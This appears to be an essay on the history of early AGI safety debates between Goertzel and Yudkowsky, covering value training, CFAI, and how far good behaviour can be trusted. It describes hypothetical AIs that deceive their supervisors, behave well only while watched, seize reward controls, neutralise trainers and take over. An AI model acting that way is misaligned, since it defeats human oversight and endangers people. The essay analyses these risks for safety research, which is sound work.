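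CFAI's idea of Friendliness was broader than this summary suggests. Yudkowsky's working model was an AI that tries to fulfil the requests of "sentient entities" and avoids causing them involuntary pain, death or alteration. Goertzel's second complaint still applies, however, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to base its final standard on the psychology that nearly all humans share, and a nonhuman mind has no reason of its own to care about that psychology.

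### Yudkowsky's reply on basic-level categories

On 6 May, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* that Goertzel had confused category structure (which concepts are more general than others) with event structure (what leads to what).

CFAI arranges goals by what leads to what. Getting into a car is a subgoal of driving to work because it helps a person get there, although it is not a kind of driving to work. In one of CFAI's numerical examples, an action has a desirability of 14.81, and an event with an 83% chance of leading to it gets 83% of that, or 12.29, regardless of how abstract the event or the action is.

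Goertzel's derived values are particular cases of a general value, while CFAI's subgoals are means to an end, and a very general means can serve a very specific end. This distinction largely answers the charge that CFAI's hierarchy is upside down, but it does not show that CFAI's arrangement would last. Goertzel hypothesized that more abstract goals come to control more specific ones in any complex mind, even one designed to work differently.

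Yudkowsky thought that goals usually centre on basic-level categories, a term from psychology for concepts of middling generality. These are typically the most abstract categories that a person can picture, or whose members a person can handle with the same movements. For example, most people can picture a chair and know how to sit on one, but cannot picture furniture in general. He suggested that people choose such goals because they are easy to think about, and that evolution had fitted human minds to the most useful regularities at this level. Much of Friendliness might already be basic-level for humans. If not, a developing AI might come to see the central concepts of Friendliness that way, with some help from its programmers.

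The evidence for this comes from human psychology and concerns which goals people find convenient to think about. Such a goal could still be lost when a mind redesigns itself. A program without a body might also have very different basic-level categories, although Yudkowsky allowed for that.

Human values are also a problem for Goertzel's scheme, in which abstract values are supposed to control concrete ones. His own examples of basic human values include valuing oneself extremely highly, which is a concrete value. Many parents would put their own child before children in general. In both cases the concrete value outranks the abstract one. Goertzel could answer that humans do not rewrite their own minds, but neither side had evidence from a mind that did.

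In the end, Yudkowsky made his case depend less on how abstract the values were. He saw no great difficulty in stabilising a system with highly abstract central values if two conditions held. The abstract categories had to stay open to feedback, even if only from a programmer pressing a yes/no button, and they needed known connections to concrete things the AI could sense or act on. He could therefore accept Goertzel's abstract values in principle, but Goertzel considered a concrete value at the top unworkable.

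### Easy and hard values in Novamente

Goertzel divided the values he wanted a machine to have into "Easy" and "Hard", based on how readily he thought programmers could wire them in. The easy values included creating new patterns, maintaining diversity, preserving patterns that had proved valuable and keeping the system itself healthy. A program can measure all of these mathematically. The hard values were preserving life, making other living or intelligent systems happy, and valuing human happiness and existence. A newly started machine has no concept of life or happiness, and Goertzel thought both were too subtle to write in by hand.

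He was unsure whether health belonged among the basic values. In theory, a machine that cared about others could work out that it should look after itself for their sake. But his team had found with early prototypes that this was too slow. A young system needs to know immediately that using up all its memory is bad, without first working out the consequences for the universe. He thought programmers might remove this value later.

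The values would affect Novamente's behaviour through the PleasureNode, a part of the program loosely equivalent to the signals that produce pleasure in a human brain. The design worked as follows:

1. The programmers wire the PleasureNode so that its satisfaction rises when the system finds new patterns, knows a diverse set of them or preserves old ones that have been useful.
2. The system tries to increase this satisfaction. Because different activities pay off over different periods, it has to develop subgoals, many of which have no obvious connection with pleasure.
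3. The programmers give trainers a direct way to raise the system's pleasure. The trainers use it when the system is in the presence of living things or happy people.
4. After many repetitions, the system learns to regard life and happiness as valuable.

Goertzel also considered waiting until Novamente had formed a concept of human happiness and then connecting it to the PleasureNode, but he expected training to work better. The concept would be hard to find because Novamente represented most concepts as fuzzy sets of nodes and links, together with the patterns of activity they set off across the whole system. Connecting the concept to pleasure might also change it, and the system might undo the connection when it next modified itself.

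Training would still depend on what the machine could perceive. Humans are born with a great deal of brain circuitry for recognising faces, which helps them tell whether someone is happy. Novamente had nothing comparable, and Goertzel was putting off work on vision and hearing for at least a couple of years because he thought other problems were harder. He warned that a machine without such abilities could reach superhuman intelligence without ever learning to tell whether a person was happy, and might focus on mathematics or weather data instead.

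### Teaching the value of human happiness

Suppose trainers want Novamente, which now has a camera and a microphone, to value human happiness. A woman comes in, opens a letter and laughs with delight, and a trainer raises the system's pleasure. The next visitor is miserable, so the trainer does nothing. After hundreds of visits, the system expects pleasure when it sees smiles and hears laughter, so it starts telling jokes.

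At this stage the system may have learned only that smiles are good. The trainers therefore bring in an actor who smiles while describing a bereavement, and they do not reward the system. They do reward it when a man weeps with relief because his daughter is safe. These cases separate happiness from its usual signs, so if the system still predicts the trainers' responses, it must have learned something closer to what they meant.

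The system received pleasure whenever a trainer chose to give it, so it could have learned to value whatever makes trainers operate the control, rather than what they meant to teach. Both explanations fit every lesson equally well. The trainers cannot rule this out by adding examples, because every new example comes with the same signal. Yudkowsky's later argument for premise 3 rests on the same difficulty, which is that a set of examples always fits more than one rule.

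Taught values may also fade after the lessons stop. Suppose the wired values give the system two units of pleasure for an hour with weather data and one unit for an hour with people. The trainers add three units for each hour it spends with happy people, for a total of four, so it chooses people. When the trainers leave, an hour with people gives one unit again, and the system will go back to the weather data unless training has changed what pleases it as well as what it expects. Goertzel believed that repeated pleasure would teach lasting values, but he did not explain how they would persist without the trainers. The easy values do not have this problem because the PleasureNode continues to reward them automatically.

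### The timing problem

Goertzel himself pointed out that nobody can give a machine the hard values until it has formed its own concepts of life and happiness. By then it will probably have a very complex, self-organising mind, which "may be very difficult for us to manipulate in a useful way". Teachers therefore have to work after the machine can understand the lesson but while they can still adjust its mind, and there is no guarantee that such a period will exist.

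This problem affects training less than late rewiring, since trainers can begin before the concepts are complete. A machine that feels pleasure in the company of happy people has a reason to notice what they have in common. However, the machine first attaches value to a crude concept, such as smiling, and its teachers must make sure that the value moves to the better concept as it develops.

Two decades later, in *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well*, Goertzel (2023) reported that large language models such as GPT-4 were good at judging, from a written description, whether an action was right by ordinary moral standards. Because he considered these models far from general intelligence, he inferred that ethical reasoning was not among the harder problems of AGI. If so, a machine can have workable ideas of harm and happiness early, while people can still retrain it. They would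 still need to make it act on those ideas, which was the purpose of the PleasureNode.

### How CFAI's lessons differed

Goertzel acknowledged that CFAI described moral training in some detail. He thought training in Friendliness might be worthwhile, but wanted to spend at least as much effort on more general lessons, such as the value of life.

A larger difference was in how the machine used a teacher's approval. Novamente received approval as pleasure, which it was trying to obtain, so it could have satisfied its PleasureNode by learning to operate the trainers' control itself. A CFAI machine would use approval only as evidence about what Friendliness is. It would have no reason to type its own praise, because it would learn nothing about Friendliness by doing so.

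The same difference affects how each machine would handle a teacher's mistake. Novamente's trainers could correct a bad lesson with further training as long as they remained in control. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look for such mistakes itself. He thought that if the AI's structure was good enough, even a teacher working from gut instinct might succeed. He stressed "might" because an AI without strong initial ideas about what to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways.

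Yudkowsky also set a deadline in CFAI. By the time an AI could block changes to its goals and see a reason to do so, it had to be uncertain about its supergoals and believe that its programmers usually knew better. A mature AI with these features would help its teachers improve its values, so they could keep teaching it after its mind became complicated. This would solve Goertzel's timing problem, but only if the structure worked, and by 2006 Yudkowsky no longer defended CFAI's positive proposals.

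In 2002 Goertzel and Yudkowsky already agreed that a machine would not come to care about people on its own, that fixed rules would not make it care, and that humans would have to teach it to. They disagreed about what the machine needed before the teaching could be trusted. Goertzel thought it needed a set of general values in the right arrangement, while Yudkowsky thought it needed a goal system that treated its teachers as fallible sources of evidence. They also disagreed about whether CFAI's goal system would survive self-modification. Goertzel thought it extremely likely to fail and took Yudkowsky to think the opposite, but he wrote that nobody yet had the science to estimate the probability.

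He expected the easy values to last longest in his own design and gave the hard ones "at least a prayer of survival". This is a serious weakness because the hard values are the ones that protect people. A machine that kept only the easy values could go on producing new and varied patterns in a world without humans.

### Teaching by example

Goertzel continued to revise the scheme. In February 2004, Goertzel (2004), in *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, distinguished specific ethical rules from the systems that generate new rules, and both from abstract principles about what is desirable in the universe. Three years later he and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, a colleague at Novamente, turned to how teachers should behave. In 2007, Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, proposed five principles, which they wanted both humans and machines to follow:

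- **Imitability:** act in a way that you would want others to copy in a comparable situation.
- **Comprehensibility:** act so that others can understand the principles behind what you do.
- **Experiential groundedness:** do not expect an agent to follow a principle until it has met many examples of it in practice.
- **Categorical imperative:** act on principles that you would be happy to see as universal laws, an idea they took from Immanuel Kant.
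- **Logical coherence:** keep the principles roughly consistent with one another.

Imitability is Bugaj and Goertzel's version of the Golden Rule, which they thought people had to interpret sensibly. Parents clean a baby without wanting the baby to clean them, but they may hope their child will look after them in old age. The five principles can also conflict. For example, someone who acted only on principles that a two-year-old or a dog could understand would treat both badly. Bugaj and Goertzel concluded that no agent could satisfy all five completely and that ethical judgement consists largely of balancing them.

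Bugaj and Goertzel put a new emphasis on imitation. Novamente's agents now learned partly by copying, so a teacher who praised honesty and then lied might teach lying. Bugaj and Goertzel wanted teachers to follow their own principles in front of the machine, choose lessons relevant to its life, and put it in real situations where they could reward or reproach its decisions. They also wanted people to treat AGIs well. They described Isaac Asimov's fictional law that robots must obey humans as a call for slavery, and warned that an oppressed machine might turn on people like a rebellious teenager.

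The Institute had dismissed the idea of rebellious robots because rebellion would require human instincts that nobody had put in. A machine that learns by imitation could acquire something similar by accident, so that argument does not fully cover it. But copying an aggressive act is different from resenting one's own treatment. To argue that a machine might feel such resentment, Bugaj and Goertzel relied mainly on comparisons with children and with human slavery.

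Bugaj and Goertzel thought training and experience would be enough if hardware or software limits kept the machine near human intelligence. In a soft takeoff, people could keep teaching the machine as it improved, though they would also have to persuade it to care about humanity. In a hard takeoff, there would be no time to refine anything, so everything would have to be "codified in the system at launch".

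This last case comes close to the first-try requirement. The remaining disagreement was about which values to give the machine. Bugaj and Goertzel thought an advanced mind would argue itself out of a single "be nice" supergoal or a list of prohibitions, so they wanted a richer system of ethics, combined with empathy, that it would keep finding convincing. They also wrote that only a "truly irresponsible" team would launch such a machine without first training it in an intelligence-capped form. Capped training makes early mistakes repairable, but the team must still decide when to remove the cap. It would have to judge from the machine's behaviour up to then, which may be unreliable evidence if premise 3 is right.

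### Stages of ethical development

At a 2008 workshop following AGI-08, the first conference on artificial general intelligence, Goertzel and Bugaj presented a theory of how a machine's ethics might mature. They combined Lawrence Kohlberg's account of human moral development, which focused on how people reason about justice, with Carol Gilligan's, which emphasised empathy and relationships. They held that a mind needs to integrate both to become ethically mature. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) set out the theory's four stages in an appendix to *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*.

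| Stage | How the machine thinks | How it treats others |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Like an infant or young child | It shows empathy only erratically and has no consistent regard for others' rights or feelings. |
| Conventional | Concretely, with a limited grasp of other minds | It understands the Golden Rule, fairness and law, and feels most empathy for those like itself. |
| Mature | With formal, abstract reasoning | It makes its principles coherent, and uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar beings and to decide when to follow it. |
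| Enlightened | By reflecting on its own thinking | It has compassion for all sentient beings, distrusts moral certainty and will revise its deepest beliefs. |

The theory gives teachers an order for their lessons. Goertzel and Pitt gave the example of an AGI that has not yet learned to share with its peers. A lecture on the nature of justice would give it words it could not connect with anything, but the same lecture could help it with difficult cases after it had dealt with everyday questions of fairness.

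Goertzel and Bugaj drew the stages from studies of people, whose abilities and moral understanding develop together over many years. A machine might reach superhuman ability while still at the conventional stage. That would be a bad time for it to escape correction, because the beings most like it would be other machines, and Goertzel and Bugaj thought systematic disobedience was possible at that stage. Teachers could try to hold back its abilities until its ethics caught up, but they would need a reliable way to tell which stage it had reached. A machine that knew what enlightened people say could give their answers without sharing their values.

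In Goertzel and Bugaj's highest stage, the machine is willing to revise its moral beliefs. Yudkowsky had tried to build this willingness into CFAI's goal system from the start, whereas Goertzel and Bugaj expected it to result from a long education. Their machine would have less reason to accept correction in the earlier stages.

### What later work kept and changed

By 2012 Goertzel was working on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In *Nine Ways*, he and Joel Pitt wrote that nobody could guarantee a Friendly AGI and that builders should try to improve the odds. They kept the idea of matching lessons to stages, and planned for human players to teach OpenCog's characters in a virtual world. *The Engineering and Development of Ethics*, a chapter written with Bugaj and Pitt, continued this work in a 2014 book by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller.

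The biggest change was to the goal system. Goertzel and Pitt now recommended giving the system one or more explicit top goals. It would derive subgoals from these and spend a significant part of its activity pursuing them. They thought this would be safer than copying human motivation, since people with great power often behave unethically. This was closer to CFAI than the 2002 essay had been, although they left room for spontaneous activity and wanted to embed each top goal in a network of related concepts. The network was meant to make the goal harder to remove, because the concepts around it would have a similar influence.

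Goertzel and Pitt also intended OpenCog's eventual top goals to be human-Friendly, but ten years after the original essay, they had not yet implemented these hard values. OpenCog's virtual agents sought energy, certainty and the company of others, and Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen these motives specifically to promote Friendliness.

Other AGI researchers took up the idea of a moral education. In *Safe Baby AGI* (2015), Bieger, Thórisson and Wang argued that any practical AGI would begin in a relatively harmless, baby-like state, with little knowledge and few resources, and that educating it properly was the best hope for safety. They cited the stages of Goertzel and Bugaj as one possible guide. They added that a machine is unlikely to consider using skills it has never learned, so teachers could show it peaceful ways to achieve its goals and avoid exposing it to warfare.

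Bieger and his co-authors relied more on supervision than Goertzel had in 2002. They thought teachers could easily notice if a young machine was radically improving itself, and that it would not become an existential threat in a single step, so teachers could intervene and let it develop only as far as they were comfortable. Supervision makes early lessons safer but doesn't solve Goertzel's timing problem, because a machine is most harmless when it understands least of what people are teaching it. Bieger and his co-authors expected to improve safety by studying running systems, and thought that until such systems existed, any proposal about their safety could rest only on "weak conjecture".

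## Whether builders could learn what they needed along the way

Goertzel had put similar trust in running systems in early 2003, when he and Yudkowsky argued on the AGI list about how much a builder needs to know in advance. Their argument bears on premise 3, that an AI's good behaviour before it escapes control does not show what it will do afterwards. If the premise is false, builders can test a machine's values much as engineers test a bridge or an engine; otherwise, they may collect years of encouraging results that mean very little.

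### What Goertzel expected from experiment

Yudkowsky summarised Goertzel's position and invited him to correct it. As Yudkowsky understood it, Goertzel thought that both the programmers and the AI would learn about morality from experience. The programmers would give the AI feedback on moral questions, reinforce the right behaviour and discover the deeper problems while raising it. Nobody could realistically work out an elaborate theory beforehand, but an informal one would be enough to start with. On this view, builders should focus on making an AI at all, because that was the hardest part and everyone had failed at it so far.

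Goertzel replied that this was almost a good summary but understated his uncertainty. He was not at all sure that an informal theory would be enough for programmers to build an AGI whose later development was good for both humans and AGIs. As the work progressed, they might find they needed a systematic theory to proceed safely. But he suspected that he would have to understand much more about AGI before he felt this need, and that he could gain that understanding only by experimenting with AGI systems.

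Goertzel also doubted that anyone yet knew enough about AGI to formulate such a theory. Shane Legg, another member of the list and later a co-founder of DeepMind, expected to learn more from mathematics than Goertzel did. Goertzel thought mathematical theory would become really useful only when it developed alongside practical work.

Yudkowsky thought the correction changed little, because Goertzel was now relying on experiment to tell him whether he needed a theory. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can know whether a theory is necessary without having one. Based on his own theory, he predicted that a builder would solve enough of the real problems to feel enthusiastic about the progress. But if the builder had made certain basic errors, the AI would do nothing to contradict the builder's expectations until it was too late. He wrote that the worst thing about having no model was that you could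 not calculate how dangerous that was. He had originally expected to find that AI was difficult to get badly wrong, which would have let him relax or put his energy into building it.

This argument is too strong. People can discover that they need a theory without already having one, for example when a small machine misbehaves in a way that nobody can explain. Discovering by experiment that no theory is needed is much harder, because a machine with a hidden fault and a machine with no fault will give the same results. Goertzel said only that experience might reveal a need for theory, which is true, but he did not say how he would interpret experiments that went well.

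### The selfish AI

To show how experiments could go well and still mislead, Yudkowsky imagined a programmer with two mistaken beliefs. The programmer thinks that all morality rests on rational self-interest, and that an AGI's intelligence can grow at most in a straight line. He therefore builds an absolutely selfish AI and sees nothing wrong with it. The story then runs as follows:

1. The young AI depends on the programmer for most of its information. He tells it that cooperation serves its own interests and punishes it when it fails to cooperate. Under these conditions cooperation really does serve its interests, so it behaves well.
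2. The programmer sees a selfish machine learning to cooperate, as his theory predicted, and has no reason to look for a mistake.
3. To explain why selfish agents cooperate, he has to explain deception, since some forms of cooperation exist to guard against it. The AI now has the concepts it needs to exploit him.
4. The AI becomes intelligent enough to see that he is wrong. A selfish superintelligence would gain more by turning people into computing material than by trading with them, and its own intelligence is growing faster than he thinks.
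5. It invents a plausible theory in which humans and AIs cooperate for selfish reasons and build an enormously rich economy beyond the solar system. It presents this to the programmer as its current thinking.
6. It works out that he expects it to become about as clever as Einstein at most. It offers to design a greatly improved antibiotic if he lets it experiment with protein synthesis, which would help people and also pay for more inventions.
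7. A year later, the whole solar system has become computing material.

Yudkowsky thought the last step would take much less than a year. He chose the longer period because Goertzel disagreed with him about how fast an AI could improve itself. The programmer could therefore lose control even in a fairly slow takeoff if he kept misreading what he saw.

The programmer in this story knows that the AI is selfish because he made it selfish, and inspecting its goals would confirm this. He is wrong about what a selfish machine will do once it no longer needs him. Tools for inspecting the AI's thoughts, such as CFAI's flight recorder, could reveal the plot in steps 4 to 6, but before then the AI would behave well without plotting.

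The example is less convincing as a criticism of Goertzel in particular. He did not intend to build a selfish AI, and the design he published in 2002 combined general built-in values with training. The imaginary programmer could also have corrected his main mistake without a systematic theory of AI morality. He only had to notice that someone who can safely take everything you own has little reason to trade with you. Yudkowsky could answer that a real builder's errors would be harder to see. He wrote that every human error about AI morality he had met so far could lead to a failure of this kind, but he did not list the errors.

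The right experiment might have exposed the programmer's mistake as well. While the AI was still naive, he could have let it believe that he was not watching and given it a chance to profit by cheating him. But to think of this test, he would have had to suspect that the AI behaved well because he was supervising it, and his theory gave him no reason to suspect that. He would also have had to run the test before step 3, because an AI that understands deception may guess that it is being tested.

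### How much good behaviour proves

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose an inspector does not know whether a machine is benevolent or selfish and thinks the two equally likely. A benevolent machine has a 99% chance of getting through its supervised upbringing without an incident. A selfish one has a 95% chance, because it knows that misbehaviour does not pay while someone is watching. If the machine has a clean record, the probability that it is benevolent is:

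0.5 × 0.99 ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

The whole upbringing has raised the inspector's confidence from 50% to about 51%.

Longer supervision would help if each day were an independent trial. If a benevolent machine had a 99% chance of behaving well each day and a selfish one had a 95% chance, a hundred days of good behavior would make the inspector about 98% confident that the machine was benevolent. But if Yudkowsky's selfish AI behaves well on Monday because someone is watching, it will behave well on Tuesday for the same reason, so the extra days add little evidence.

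An inspector learns more from bad behaviour than from good. In the original example, a selfish machine is five times as likely as a benevolent one to cause an incident, so one incident would lower the inspector's confidence from 50% to about 17%. The inspector also learns more from good behaviour when the possible fault is one that a machine cannot hide or has no reason to hide. If a faulty machine had only a 20% chance of a clean record, a clean record would raise confidence from 50% to about 83%.

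Builders can therefore rely less on experiment if many of the serious faults are silent. Yudkowsky thought there was a strong possibility of a silent failure if builders got the deep theory wrong. The builders and the AI would both seem to be making fascinating discoveries about morality until the AI became superintelligent and wiped out humanity as a side effect. Goertzel agreed that this was clearly possible, but he had found nothing in Yudkowsky's writings to support even a rough estimate of its probability. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could formally prove such a thing, because it depended on how people and an AI would interact and on the patterns in people's mistakes.

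### The critical string

Yudkowsky also argued that a machine was very unlikely to be benevolent at the start unless someone had deliberately made it so. Goertzel accepted that AI morality was a deep and nonobvious challenge, and said Yudkowsky had done a great job of showing this. But he did not think any of Yudkowsky's published writings had shown there was "no significant probability of going right by accident". Yudkowsky agreed that they had not, and gave the conclusion he had reached in unpublished work.

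He claimed that a morally optimal AI must contain a "critical string", a particular piece of program or data that will not emerge from anything simpler. Builders could get it only by transferring it from existing humans or by recreating the conditions of human evolution with impossible precision. It was too long to have any real chance of appearing by accident. For illustration, the chance of getting one particular sequence of heads and tails is about one in a million for 20 coin tosses and about one in 2 × 10^90 for 300.

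He applied nearly the same argument to a lower standard: an AI that did not kill people but left them wishing for a billion years that someone had written it a little differently. More strings would meet this standard, and they could be shorter, but he thought they were still too long to occur by chance. He also thought that creating one deliberately would take as much theoretical mastery as creating the best one. If he was right, a merely tolerable AI would not be an easier first step for builders.

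Yudkowsky gave neither a length for these strings nor a derivation, so Goertzel could not check the claim. The claim also doesn't address Goertzel's plan to have people teach the machine. Yudkowsky's own argument allowed for transferring something from existing humans, and teaching is one way to do that. The critical string is a reason not to leave morality to luck, but to show that teaching might fail too, Yudkowsky needed an example like the selfish AI, which seems to learn its lessons perfectly.

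### The AIXI test

Yudkowsky complained that whenever he pointed out a flaw in an informal design, its author could dismiss it by mentioning some future feature. When he criticised Hibbard's reliance on reinforcement, Hibbard had replied that Yudkowsky was ignoring "temporal credit assignment", the process by which a learning machine works out which of its earlier actions led to a later reward. So Yudkowsky chose to test people's intuitions on AIXI, a design so completely specified that nobody could add anything to it.

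AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reward-seeking agent. Its inventor explained it in a technical report of January 2003 that later became a book chapter (Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*). At each step, AIXI receives an observation and a reward and then chooses an action. It makes the choice as follows:

1. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. Each program is a possible explanation of the world.
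2. It gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each additional binary digit. A program of ten digits therefore counts eight times as much as one of thirteen.
3. It uses the weighted programs to predict the rewards that would follow from each possible course of action.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward, and starts again when the next observation arrives.

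No real computer could do this, because it would need unlimited time and memory. Hutter therefore defined a variant, AIXItl, that considers only programs up to a set length and running time. According to *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a collection of extracts from the AGI list, this variant is provably about as intelligent as any other program within the length limit. "About" allows for constant factors that may be enormous, because AIXItl in effect tries every possible program before it chooses the best one.

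Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to imagine using his own approach to moral education on AIXI. If Yudkowsky could show that this would wipe out humanity, and Goertzel had not foreseen it, he wanted to know whether Goertzel would count it as a "practice loss". Yudkowsky said that he had one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it. He said Goertzel would not have to stop working on Novamente, only admit that he was not yet ready to create an AI of more than human ability.

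Yudkowsky did not describe the fatal flaw in that message, but later writers have described one that fits. *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue in which one speaker presents Yudkowsky's arguments along with some of his own, imagines trainers who press a punishment button whenever AIXI goes near the edge of a cliff. AIXI notices that their hands move towards the button just before each punishment. It infers that it can approach the edge safely when the hands are gone, and tests this when it gets the chance. With enough data, it works out that the best way to get rewards is to seize control of the reward button and neutralise anyone who might try to stop it. Until then, its trainers could easily think it was learning what they meant to teach it.

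Daniel Dewey made a more general version of the argument in 2011. According to a summary quoted in *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*, he showed that AIXI-like agents will find and modify whatever in their environment produces their rewards. An agent that depended on people for rewards would try to replace them with something more reliable. Hutter had also recognised that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten its teachers. But he thought any successful AI would cause this problem, and did not consider it a particular fault of AIXI.

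Goertzel had a practical reason to study this flaw, because Novamente's trainers were going to reward the system by raising its pleasure directly. But he said he did not have the time. He was typing at about 90 words a minute between more urgent tasks, and in half an hour he had to leave for a meeting about possible funding for Novamente, then finish a paper on using Novamente to study gene regulation. He hoped to spend 80% of his time on AGI itself in a couple of years, up from 30% then. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was weak evidence of what his whole team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better.

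Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought hard about AIXI either. He said that anyone who understood a mental ability well enough to program it should see almost immediately whether AIXI would have it. He concluded that someone who could not find the deadly structure in AIXI did not know how to build a safe structure into Novamente. He sympathised about the lack of time but suggested "I was feeling really tired that day" as one of the likeliest final epitaphs for the human species, since overwork would not spare researchers the consequences of a mistake.

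Goertzel was right that declining a test is different from failing it. People who build a program also learn its faults by watching it run, which nobody can do with AIXI. AIXI also has peculiarities that a practical machine might not share. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI cannot conceive of its own death and might drop an anvil on its head to see what would happen. It concludes that agents of this type are poor candidates for either a Friendly or an unFriendly AI, because they would not get far in improving themselves.

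But Yudkowsky was using AIXI as an exercise, which did not require a practical design. If a builder misses a fatal flaw in a design that fits into a few lines of mathematics, there is little reason to expect the same builder to find a similar flaw in a huge program before running it. Yudkowsky was also asking for very little, since Novamente was years away from human-level intelligence and Goertzel could have admitted that he was not ready without changing his immediate plans.

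### Yudkowsky's appeal to unpublished theory

Much of Yudkowsky's case now depended on work that Goertzel could not read. Yudkowsky described his "vast body of unpublished theory" as the counterpart to Goertzel's nonverbal intuitions, and said it would take at least a book to explain the part supporting his claim about accidents. He advised Goertzel to treat him as a possible "distant expert", someone whose conclusions rest on a long chain of reasoning the listener has not followed. He said the listener should check the conclusions that can be checked and use the results to decide how far to trust the others.

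Yudkowsky had claimed that people could easily solve certain physical problems that AIXI could not solve even in principle, which Goertzel did not believe. Yudkowsky said he had seen this as soon as he read AIXI's definition, because of a "Golden correlation" he had explained to only two other people. Since Goertzel did not know the idea, Yudkowsky gave a concrete problem that AIXItl would fail. The problem had nothing to do with Friendliness, and reward was the only measure of success.

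Legg had guessed that the problem would involve mathematical statements that a formal system cannot prove. Yudkowsky answered that AIXItl would be at least as good as people at judging those. Yudkowsky's problem was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which AIXItl plays against a copy of itself. Each player gets more by betraying, whatever the other does, but both get less if both betray than if both cooperate. Two identical players in identical positions will make the same choice, so a player who realises this has a reason to cooperate. AIXItl cannot work this out, because a full model of its copy would be too large to be among the programs it considers.

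This demonstration was useful because other people could examine it without knowing the hidden theory, and it was good evidence that Yudkowsky understood something non-obvious about AIXItl. It was much weaker evidence for the critical string, because how a machine reasons about its copies has little to do with how much information human morality contains. A listener who followed his advice might trust him more about AIXItl and remain undecided about whether morality could go right by accident.

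Yudkowsky described being undecided in a similar situation. He had once thought he understood international politics well enough to have opinions about it. He later realized he did not, but he also did not trust the real experts to tell the truth or to have his interests in mind. Since he could not tell who was right, he wrote, "I end up not knowing." Goertzel could reasonably say the same about the unpublished theory. His uncertainty would still be a good reason to be careful before launching a powerful machine, but it would not justify Yudkowsky's confidence that an approach like Goertzel's would fail.

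Yudkowsky's later views also make the unpublished theory less persuasive. By 2006 he no longer defended CFAI's positive proposals, but his confidence in his ability to find faults lasted longer. Replying to Legg in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he had worked out a handful of basic problems, which looked to him like "automatic killers", and that AGI builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those.

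In 2003 Yudkowsky said he wanted builders to feel real fear that their theories were wrong, which he distinguished from a scientist's routine admission that any theory might be. He thought that if he could convince everyone except a design's author, the bad publicity might alarm the author enough to develop a proper theory to prove him wrong. Goertzel eventually demanded in turn that the Institute write down its own argument.

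### The "Scary Idea"

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) rejected the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably lead to the end of the human race. He called this the "Scary Idea" and contrasted it with the milder claim that AGI has risks as well as benefits and might threaten humanity's survival. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics and had not found a clear logical argument for the Scary Idea anywhere. He offered to revise the essay if someone sent him one.

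In the meantime, Goertzel built an argument for the idea himself from four reasons to believe it. The economist Robin Hanson quoted the reasons at length in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, along with Goertzel's answers.

| Reason for the Scary Idea | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds is very unlikely to be friendly to humans. | This is reasonably plausible, though he was not convinced. |
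| An AGI that starts with roughly human values is likely to change rapidly into something with little or no respect for them. | Human values have evolved and already take several forms, so they are probably fairly robust. |
| Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping them. | A hard takeoff is possible, but very unlikely before an AGI matches a highly intelligent human. Progress to that point will be somewhat gradual. |
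| A hard takeoff is highly likely to produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist, unless its design was provably Friendly. | He agreed with this much less than with the first reason, and doubted that provably safe AGI was even feasible. |

Goertzel thought the argument made sense for anyone who accepted its premises. He repeated his general objection from 2003 that showing something frightening is possible is very different from showing it is likely. He now called the first reason, which resembles the critical string, reasonably plausible. Conceding this did not weaken his position, because no builder was proposing to pick a mind at random.

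Goertzel's second reason, that human values are robust, was more important for his own plans. If they are robust, a machine that learns them imperfectly may still treat people acceptably, and its teachers can refine its values later. Yudkowsky had ruled this out in 2003 when he said that a tolerable AI was not substantially easier to make than an optimal one. Goertzel's evidence was that human values already vary. But they vary among people who share a biology, as he had pointed out in his 2002 essay, so builders can infer little from this variation about how far a machine's values could drift before people suffered.

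His alternative was to build early-stage AGI systems and study their cognition and ethics empirically, "in the usual manner of science". Gradual progress would help, because it would give researchers many systems to study before any became dangerous. However, a physicist can usually assume that objects behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, while an AI may eventually know that people are studying it and what they hope to see, as the selfish AI did. Researchers could learn a great deal from earlier systems, but they would need some other reason to think that the lessons still applied once an AI knew this.

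Hanson also rejected the Institute's position, but for different reasons. He doubted that an unnoticed machine in a basement could take over the world within a month. Even if one could, he thought its makers had only a remote chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design, and a small, secretive team even less. He expected competition to produce machines with values unlike those of present-day people, and saw little point in trying to coordinate against this any time soon. If he was right, a builder could teach one machine well and still have little influence on what later machines valued.

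### The 2012 dialogue

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a debate with the Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, Goertzel said that his 2010 essay still reflected his basic opinion. After the essay appeared, Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the Institute's staff, had told Goertzel that he would write a rigorous argument for the Scary Idea, but neither Anissimov nor anyone else at the Institute had done so.

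Goertzel said he did not mind if people at the Institute held the Scary Idea as an intuition. He had written the essay because its supporters were leaving comments on his blog saying the Institute had proved that OpenCog would kill everyone if it reached human-level intelligence. He would have welcomed a careful argument in the style of analytic philosophy, like David Chalmers's recent paper on the singularity, and did not insist on a mathematical proof.

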